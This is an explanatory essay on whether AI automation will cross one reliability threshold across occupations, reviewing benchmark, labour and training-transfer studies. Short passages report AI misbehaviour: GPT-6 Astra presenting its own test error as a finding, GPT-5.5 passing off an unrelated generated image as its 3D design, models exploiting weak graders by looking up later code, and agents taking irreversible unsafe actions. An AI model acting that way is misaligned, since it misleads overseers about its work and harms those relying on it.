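where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest task sets a ceiling on output, even if machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else.

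Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and an economy has ten equally important tasks. If workers stay on their current tasks, unlimited machine output on five tasks only doubles total output. Unlimited machine output on nine tasks multiplies total output by ten, and total output becomes unlimited only when machine output is unlimited on all ten.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to US data and used it to simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. These simulations are preliminary and depend heavily on how fast automation spreads from task to task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies weak links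 as the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers and company heads do.

Weak links make a sudden change more plausible within a single job but less plausible across many jobs at once, because the last task to be automated differs from job to job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, with management consultants, who also analyse data, design presentations, coordinate teams and look after clients. A trucking company could replace a driver once a machine drives safely enough on the company's routes. Safer driving wouldn't help a consulting firm whose AI agents already make excellent slides but can't be trusted alone with a client.

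## Is AI performance rising across occupations together?

Jobs that differ in their last unautomated task could still become automatable at about the same time if AI were improving at all of those tasks together. The strong threshold claim depends on this. To test it, researchers have to run the same models on many kinds of work and judge the results by a similar standard. That is expensive because, for most kinds of work, only someone who knows the job can tell whether the result is good.

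### Waves and tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, is the broadest attempt to answer this question. It describes two ways that automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at one set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and then the same happens with the next set. In a rising tide, AI's success rate improves gradually on most tasks at once.

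The two differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the drop is steep, AI almost always succeeds or almost always fails on most tasks, and an improvement turns failure into success on the few in between. If the drop is gradual, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on every task.

The researchers took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They used GPT-4 to select those where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time, which removed purely physical work. They created two specific assignments for each task, and five models from a pool of more than 40 answered each assignment. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 meant average quality,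 and a 9 meant superior quality. The first results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

They then fitted a logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

T is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success changes with T. When a rating of 7 or more counts as success, β is −0.31, so making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate to about 52%. Refitting METR's original software data gave a β of −1.08, which is more than three times as steep.

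Leading models succeeded at about 50% of three- to four-hour tasks in mid-2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the task length at which they succeeded half the time grew from three or four hours to a week, but the length at which they succeeded 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes. METR's 50% horizon was only four to six times as long as its 80% horizon, while the gap here is several hundredfold.

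That makes it misleading to measure progress by feasible task length, which doubled every 3.8 months at any given success rate. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, raising it slightly greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 50%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to use the failure rate, which halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, depending on task length. The compounding formula and METR's original trend together implied that it would halve every seven months.

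If progress continues at the same pace, most of the tasks will reach 80% to 95% success at the minimally sufficient level by 2029. The success rate for tasks that take a few hours would be close to 90%. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that a later version of the study, with more than 60,000 ratings, projects 88% to 97% by 2030. Both versions project near-perfect results several years later.

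The extra wait follows from the researchers' model, in which the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grow at a constant percentage rate. Going from 50% to 90% success multiplies the odds by nine, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by eleven. If the first increase takes about five years, from mid-2024 to 2029, the second takes about five and a half. That would put 99% success in the mid-2030s and 99.9% around 2040.

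Those dates are much less certain than the projections for 2029, because other curves that fit the existing data could differ widely near 100%. Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as the fast end of what to expect, since companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. But their first results stop at models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and AI has improved a lot since.

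### A common rise without a sudden jump

If the obstacles in each field were unrelated, a new model would probably do much better in some fields and no better in others. A broad rise fits a common cause better, but it doesn't prove one. Performance would also rise broadly if companies collected training data for many fields at the same time and each field improved from its own data.

The study is also less direct on this point than it may seem. Mertens and colleagues estimated the rise over time for all kinds of work together. For separate job families, they report how often the models succeeded overall, and these are some of the results:

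| Job family | Ratings | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,395 | 66% |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63% |
| Education and library | 1,615 | 60% |
| Business and financial operations | 1,475 | 57% |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 56% |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% |
| Legal | 250 | 47% |

Different performance levels don't imply that AI is advancing at different rates in different occupations, though Murray takes this spread as a sign that it is. Some of the spread may also come from the raters, since lawyers might be stricter than nurses.

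If every job family is improving at the overall pace, management is about 15 months behind health care, and legal work is about two and a half years behind installation and repair. Installation and repair had the highest success rate, 73%, though from only 120 ratings. So if every employer needed the same success rate, text-based tasks in most fields would reach it within a few years of each other. This is the most favourable evidence for the strong threshold claim in any of these studies.

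But employers need different success rates, which matters a great deal when performance rises slowly. At the study's pace, going from 80% to 99% takes more than seven years. Even with identical agents, a firm that can tolerate 20% bad results would automate years before one that can tolerate only 1%. Most of the delay between occupations would come from differences in how serious a mistake is. The gradual rise also rules out the jump that the threshold claim predicts, at least for the economy as a whole, although single firms might still reorganise their work abruptly.

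The flat curve may partly reflect how the study worked. Each prompt contained everything the model needed, and the models didn't have to open files, use software or go back and forth with colleagues. Errors therefore had less chance to accumulate in a task that takes a person two days than they would in an agent's run of two hundred actions. Disagreement among raters and errors in their estimates of how long tasks take would also flatten the curve. Pooling models of different ability might too, although Mertens and colleagues found no sign of steeper curves for individual models in the limited data they had.

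In the same study, the effect of task length varied by field. In about a quarter of the job families, AI success clearly fell as tasks got longer, most steeply in personal care and service. In the rest, the slope was not distinguishable from zero.

### Similar trends from very different levels

In 2025, METR compared fields, including self-driving, by converting results on other benchmarks into time horizons. It found that time horizons had grown exponentially in other domains as well as in software, but from very different starting points.

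If two fields have the same doubling time, the one with the shorter horizon stays behind by a fixed interval. For example, if both horizons double every four months and one is a hundredth as long as the other, the field with the shorter horizon trails by 27 months. If its horizon is a thousandth as long, it trails by 40 months.

Doubling times for AI's time horizons differ across fields. Mertens and colleagues summarise METR's results as showing horizons that double every two to six months, with some exceptions. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, so two fields growing at those rates would soon be far apart even if they started at the same level.

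Even for software, researchers know the growth rate of AI time horizons better than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long its tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in METR's human times were as large as the differences between individual people's times. The human times are uncertain partly because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

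The newest models are uneven too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and calculates versions of it for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first overall on a benchmark of commercially valuable work in November 2026, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. If one underlying quantity determined performance everywhere, the best model in one field would be the best in all of them.

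### When nobody can check the answer quickly

Progress may be unusually fast on tasks that a program can mark, like METR's original ones, because companies can train models on them by trial and error. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues examined abilities that matter for automating AI research and concluded that these are also getting harder to measure.

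METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models still improved exponentially on some kinds of task, but they did worse on tasks that required judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. Another task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess.

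Accounts of the test-design results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". So models seem to be improving at this kind of judgement too, from a lower starting point. Nobody can say whether they are improving as fast as at coding, because a few ratings like these are too coarse to give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

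METR found the same gap within programming, where agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

Figures from AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' data with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

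If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is right, the gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on everyday research work is widening, even at one company using its own models. However, four months is a short period, and the comparison depends on extrapolated horizons that METR didn't measure.

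### Freelance projects and office work

Scores are far lower when AI has to deliver finished work to a client. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

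The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 reaches 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reaches 15.8%. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.)

The odds of success on these projects therefore rose about sevenfold in less than a year, whereas in the MIT study they grew by a factor of about one and a half each year. Not all of this difference comes from better models. The newest three models worked in a desktop environment with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50. Still, better models surely account for part of the rise, which suggests that the MIT projection may be too slow for current agents.

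AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project went up. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't work for this mix of projects. This result and the flat curves from MIT both suggest that human working time is a poor guide to what AI can do outside software, so we can't expect AI to reach occupations in order of how long their tasks take.

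Epoch AI tried to automate its own office work by giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

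The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. After an error like this, an agent can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a worthless report.

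In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its overall index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees. This is a small test at one unusual employer, but the graders knew exactly what they wanted from the work, which is rare.

AI did become reliable enough at one task, basic chart-making, for Epoch's staff to partly automate it. Epoch removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. People still do the other tasks in the same office.

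The kinds of failure that remain may also be changing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks. Mollick thinks its weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and are harder to describe. This is one user's impression, but it agrees with Epoch's examples. Making each step more reliable wouldn't help much with a cluttered chart or a badly chosen experiment.

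### Why the scores differ so much

Several of these studies tested GPT-5, so comparing its results shows roughly how much scores depend on the test. The figure for the Remote Labor Index comes from a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article.

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | The whole project is at least as good as a professional's | 1.7% |
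| GDPval | Graders rate the work as good as an expert's or better | 39% |
| MIT study | A manager could use the answer without edits | About 65% (leading models together, on tasks of three to four hours) |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The MIT researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4 predicted a language model would help with, and the models could answer in text. Freelance clients want 3D models, videos and sound files, which agents have to make in professional software. According to the same comment, 36% of failures on the Remote Labor Index involved incomplete or malformed files, and 46% involved work below a professional standard.

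OpenAI's GDPval lies between the two. It has 220 tasks, and experts in each occupation judge the results. Kan and colleagues say GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy, and they object to this approach. Their benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on areas such as chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. They argue that AI's impact will be concentrated in a few fields because many tasks are already not worth the price of the best models. Their selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but finding out whether AI performance is rising across occupations together requires testing ordinary occupations as well.

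The standard for acceptable work can matter even more than the tasks. In mid-2024, leading models in the MIT study gave minimally sufficient answers half the time on tasks of about three hours. When Mertens and colleagues held the same answers to a standard of average quality, that task length fell twentyfold, to nine minutes. The models did not reach 50% for superior quality at any task length.

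Epoch's score of 65% differs again because it is the share of requirements met, and a piece of work usually has to meet all of them. A model could therefore score 65% and still produce almost no usable work. If a report had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, only about 1% of its reports would meet all ten.

Measured performance also depends on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it to match the human acceptance rate on earlier models. On new models, it accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%.

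In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so automatic grading can show which one is better. But testing for a threshold requires knowing whether a model has reached the level an employer requires, which automatic grading can't show.

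### The work that hardly anyone has measured

Agent benchmarks cover the labour market very unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match the tasks in 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations. On a sample, human annotators agreed with the model's matches about 90% of the time.

Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. These are some of the fields that get very little, even though most of the work in them is digital:

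| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks similarly concentrate on two skills, finding information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment by the researchers' estimate. They largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval, which has the widest coverage of any benchmark in the comparison, covers fewer than half of the fields.

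Wang and colleagues think that developers choose fields mainly for convenience, because some tasks are easy to write down and check. This could bias the evidence that performance is rising across occupations together. If AI improves fastest where checking is easy, most benchmarks measure the work where AI is improving fastest, and their similar trends are weak evidence about other work.

The MIT study is one of the few sources on the neglected fields. Law, management, and architecture and engineering had three of its four lowest success rates, at 47%, 53% and 53%. Computing scored 56%, also below the overall average of 60%, so the neglected fields weren't much worse than computing when people judged everything on the same scale. But all of these scores are for written answers to self-contained questions. Managers also have to persuade reluctant colleagues and notice that a project is in trouble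 before anybody reports it, and none of these studies measures how quickly AI is getting better at that.

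## Do general advances fix failures, or must each field be worked on separately?

The broad rise that Mertens and colleagues measured could have come from a general advance or from separate work on many fields at once. The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has yet targeted, because only a general advance would improve AI's performance on them.

The general ways to improve models are to make them larger, to use more computation per answer, and to use reinforcement learning to teach them to check their work and recover from mistakes. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.) The local ways are practice tasks for one kind of work, custom tools and checks, and patches for known failures. Reinforcement learning can be general or local. An agent that practises refunds might learn one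 shop's refund policy, or it might learn to look up the relevant policy before acting, which would also help with insurance claims.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models do better in most fields, although Rabanser and colleagues found that they are often no more consistent than smaller ones. Companies usually change the training data when they make a model larger, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

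Giving a model more computation per answer works well in mathematics. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares the laboratory's standard model with a version allowed to reason for longer. On a set of olympiad problems, the longer-reasoning version wrote about two-thirds more text and solved 84.5%, compared with 78.3% for the standard model.

Extra computation is less dependable for agents. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe an evaluation of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped. Longer reasoning stopped helping once the agents had too much text to keep track of, and more attempts helped little because the agents couldn't identify which one had worked. So how much this general method helps in a field depends partly on whether the field has a way to recognise a right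 answer.

Reinforcement learning seems to produce habits that carry over more widely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the AI training business for Epoch AI in early 2026, quote Karpathy as saying that models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning without being taught them. One such habit, rechecking work, can be excessive. In some tool-use tests, DeepSeek's model rechecked its work so often that it ran out of room for text. Rechecking also doesn't replace knowledge of the particular job, since an agent that checks every refund still needs to know what a correct refund looks like.

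### How a training environment works

A reinforcement-learning environment is a piece of software in which a model can practise, and it comes with tasks and a way of marking them. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Excel, where training might go like this:

1. The model gets a task, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data.
2. It attempts the task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the spreadsheet.
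3. A grader, usually a program, compares each result with a reference solution and gives it a score.
4. The training algorithm changes the model so that it more often does what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

The last step only works if some attempts succeed and others fail, because the algorithm learns from differences in their scores. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time on a new task, and one said a developer might drop the task once success reaches about 70%.

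Practice becomes an inefficient way to make a model more reliable once it rarely fails. If a model succeeds 99% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no failures, and at 99.9% the chance is 94%. The model would learn nothing from those batches, so most of the computation would be wasted. Developers can look for harder versions of the task, but someone has to work out what makes it harder.

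Reinforcement learning also does little for tasks that a model always fails. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several simulated settings. In one, a science laboratory, its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. The researchers first had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations from that setting, which raised its success rate to 18%. Reinforcement learning then added 20 points.

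### What the spending says about transfer

According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would total several million dollars. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one supplier, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million.

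Total spending on environments is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. But Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and rising fast. Even $1 billion would be small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research and development computing in 2026.

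Patel sees these purchases as a sign that models don't generalise well. If models could soon learn on the job, as people do, there would be little point in teaching them Excel in advance. Amodei sees the environments as a way to build general skill rather than to teach every skill. Video Highlight's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, a summary of a February 2026 interview, gives his view that the aim is to expose models to enough variety that they generalise, as successive GPT models did.

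The spending fits either view, since a company would buy environments for many fields both to cover each field and to give a model varied training. The choice of environments is slightly better evidence. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in office work such as filing expense reports, and one said that AI companies focus on what is valuable and measurable. Another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. These comments seem to fit better with buying skills for particular markets, but they are weak evidence compared with the results of training a model in one field and testing it in others.

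### Does practice in one field help in another?

Liu and colleagues trained a model in one of four settings at a time, and it usually got worse in the others. Training it to shop on a simulated website raised its success rate there by 24 points, but its success rate at household tasks in a text-based simulator fell from 26% to 11%. They repeated the training with a version that had first imitated examples from three of the four settings. Whichever setting they trained this version in, its success rate fell in the other three.

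Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, damaged the model's other abilities less than training on more realistic household tasks did. Adding irrelevant details to the text the model saw also reduced the damage, presumably because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. Ordinary Sokoban training lowered its success rate at shopping from 34% to 15%, while training with the added details lowered it only to 25%.

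Training in many environments at once gives better results. DeepSeek built 1,827 small environments for tasks such as planning a trip within a budget. Reinforcement learning on these alone improved its model's results on tool-use tests set in other environments, while training on code and search did not. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model trained on about 2,000 tasks in artificial databases, each with its own set of tools. Its score rose from 74% to 84% on a simulated retail help desk and from 35% to 43% on a broader test of tool use.

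The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, found that large-scale practice on coding alone made the model better at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. This seems to contradict DeepSeek's result, but the two companies used different models and tests. The amount of practice may matter too, since MiMo's developers had more than 100,000 coding tasks, about four times as many as DeepSeek.

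In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions. Training it only on text terminals raised its score by 14 points on terminals, 12 on software engineering, 12 on web search and 5 on other tools. The gains began within the first ten training steps. Different kinds of software evidently have enough in common for this knowledge to carry over, but choosing the right action takes more than predicting its effects.

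All these tests involve text, tools or code, and most have answers that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that differ more from each other. They trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, with a program marking its answers, and another on conversation, with a second model scoring its replies on what people tend to prefer.

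| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved coding as much as training on conversation did, but it improved conversation only half as much. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored no better at conversation, so more training of the same kind probably wouldn't close the gap.

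Most of the gain in mathematics and coding appeared after only 1,000 prompts. That is very little training for a new field, so it may mainly have brought out abilities the model already had. If so, transfer will be strongest for work that is covered heavily in models' training data, and weaker for a firm's unwritten rules. The model was also small and gave single replies instead of acting over many steps.

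These studies make the strictest version of the domain-by-domain view hard to defend, because they show that developers don't have to teach every tool separately. They support the strong threshold claim less, because the gains are uneven, performance sometimes fell, and none of the studies tests whether practice with code or databases makes an agent better at managing people or advising a client.

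### The same failures at different points

Agents in different fields make similar kinds of mistake, which is one reason to expect general fixes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They gradually lengthened the tasks and sorted the failures into seven types. The same types appeared in all four settings. Common failures included making bad plans and forgetting an instruction that was still in the agent's text.

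The agents broke down at different points, though. On websites, their success rate collapsed after very few additions to the task, while on operating systems and databases it held up for longer. With simulated robots, it fell steeply from the start. The comparison can't rank the settings precisely because the work in one addition varies. It might be one or two permission checks on an operating system but two or three filtering operations in a database. Still, the results show that a shared weakness can produce very different success rates.

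The study concludes that larger models alone probably won't fix these failures and that agents need better planning and memory. The experiment didn't test this because it used older models and didn't vary their size. Better planning would itself be a general advance if one design worked in all four settings.

### Checks built for the job

On a planning test called TravelPlanner, adding a specialised check improved results far more than using a better model. The agent has to plan a trip of several days that meets many constraints at once. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 managed this 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Adding outside programs that checked plans against the constraints raised the best result to about 65%. These are old models, and the check works only for trips whose constraints someone has written in a form that a program can test.

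Rahman and colleagues tried to make checking more general. They trained a small model called Scout to find the first mistake in an agent's run, using coding and computer-use runs that people had labelled step by step. The best of six large general models found the exact step in fewer than a third of those runs. The researchers then had Scout choose among an agent's finished attempts at each task, but it didn't repair any of them.

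| Field | Attempts per task | Success without Scout | Success with Scout | Share of failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer use | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| Software engineering | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| Biology data analysis | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

In computer use, the field that supplied most of its training data, Scout removed nearly half of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general model, reached only 84.3% when it did the choosing. But in biology, which Scout had never seen, it removed only 6% of failures, even though it had the most attempts to choose from. So the skill did transfer, but most of the benefit came where the training had been. (Some of the difference may come from tasks that the agent failed on every attempt, which no choice among attempts can fix.)

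Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and assessed which safeguards could have addressed the original error. An independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed it in 74% of runs. Setting the terms of the task at the start could have in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have in 43%. These figures are closer to upper limits than to expected gains, because they are judgements from the records and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

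These safeguards are general ideas, but their details depend on the field. Judging tax returns independently requires knowledge of tax law, and a task's terms have to define what counts as finished. A company can reuse the surrounding software for a new job, but it still has to supply those details.

Some failures are specific to one system, and no general advance would fix them. In 26 of 58 runs of one system in the data, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the program around the agent then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This never happened in 126 runs of another system. A small change to the program would have prevented the false answers, but a better model wouldn't have.

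### Software as a test case

Software is the field where AI agents have come closest to suddenly taking over an occupation's tasks. In a January 2026 post, Karpathy said he wrote about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete in November, but left about 80% to agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around then. They still needed close watching because they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them.

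METR's measurements show fast progress over that period but no obvious break. The 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Steady progress can still cause a sudden change in how people work. Once a programmer can review an agent's code in less time than it takes to write it, the programmer has reason to hand most of the work to the agent within weeks, even if the agent has improved only slightly since the month before.

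So Karpathy probably did see a threshold being crossed, but it was the threshold for augmentation, since a person still read the code. Current figures are consistent with this. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while its engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored only 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The test, by the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI's changes.

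The two figures are compatible because an agent can write a high share of the merged code and still fail too often to work without review. If it drafted every change and the engineers rejected half of them, it would still have written all the code that was merged.

### What made software favourable

For years before anyone trained an agent, programmers had been producing records that AI companies could use for training, but no such archive exists of insurance claims or difficult client meetings. Public software projects contain millions of reported problems with their accepted fixes, and many also have tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. DeepSeek used an agent to turn these records into tens of thousands of working practice environments.

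Tests help during the work as well as during training, by exposing mistakes. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. But the same study found 65 unsafe actions by agents in software, computer use and science, and three-quarters of them were irreversible.

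AI developers also use AI themselves. An engineer at an AI company who gets bad code from an agent knows why it is bad and may work near the people who can fix it. Companies that make coding tools also learn from their customers. Cursor's code-completion model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept, according to Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

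Using ordinary websites and apps, like coding, has results that are easy to check, such as whether the right item was ordered. Yet agents have improved at it much more slowly than at coding. Patel thinks this is because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Models have also had a smaller amount of good training data with images, and an hour of video takes up as much of a model's memory as about a million tokens (word fragments) of text. If agents had crossed a single reliability threshold in late 2025, their computer use should have jumped along with their coding.

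Automation has advanced less in other occupations than in software. Epoch has partly automated basic chart-making but none of the other office tasks it tested, and agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even in software, the job involves more than passing tests. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass but some are better designed, and that judging design is much harder to automate.

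### Could AI do the local work?

If working on each field separately is slow, money alone may not be the reason. At $200 to $2,000 a task, writing 1,000 practice tasks for each of 1,000 occupations would cost $200 million to $2 billion. Writing 25,000 tasks per occupation, about as many as DeepSeek used for coding, would cost $5 billion to $50 billion. A large AI company could afford the first amount, and several companies together might be able to afford the second over a few years.

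Finding enough good tasks is harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more. Models also learn to exploit weak graders, for example by looking up the finished code in a project's later history. Each grader therefore goes through many rounds of testing, and most of that work must be repeated for the next field.

AI might take over much of this work. An agent built DeepSeek's environments. It gathered data, wrote the tools and invented a simple task with a program to check the answer, then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Patel expects AI to get much better at using computers once it can build accurate copies of common applications.

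If this works well, many fields could improve quickly even though each needs its own training. That would resemble what the threshold claim predicts, but the trigger would be AI's ability to build practice environments, not its success rate per step. It would also favour the same kind of work as before, because DeepSeek's method requires tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Patel's counterexamples are winning a court case, building a business and getting a candidate elected. Each may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can repeat the same trial or election a thousand times to learn which decision mattered.

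## What does the history of autonomous driving show?

Developers have spent decades trying to remove the last failures from autonomous driving, so we can use its history to test both views. If reliability has a single threshold, driverless cars should have spread quickly once they passed it. They should instead have failed in new ways in each new city if failures depend on the particular place and situation.

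Karpathy drew the idea of a "march of nines" from running Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. The Tesla team got through two or three nines in about five years. He also said that any product runs into "pockets of behavior that need patching" when it is used in the real world.

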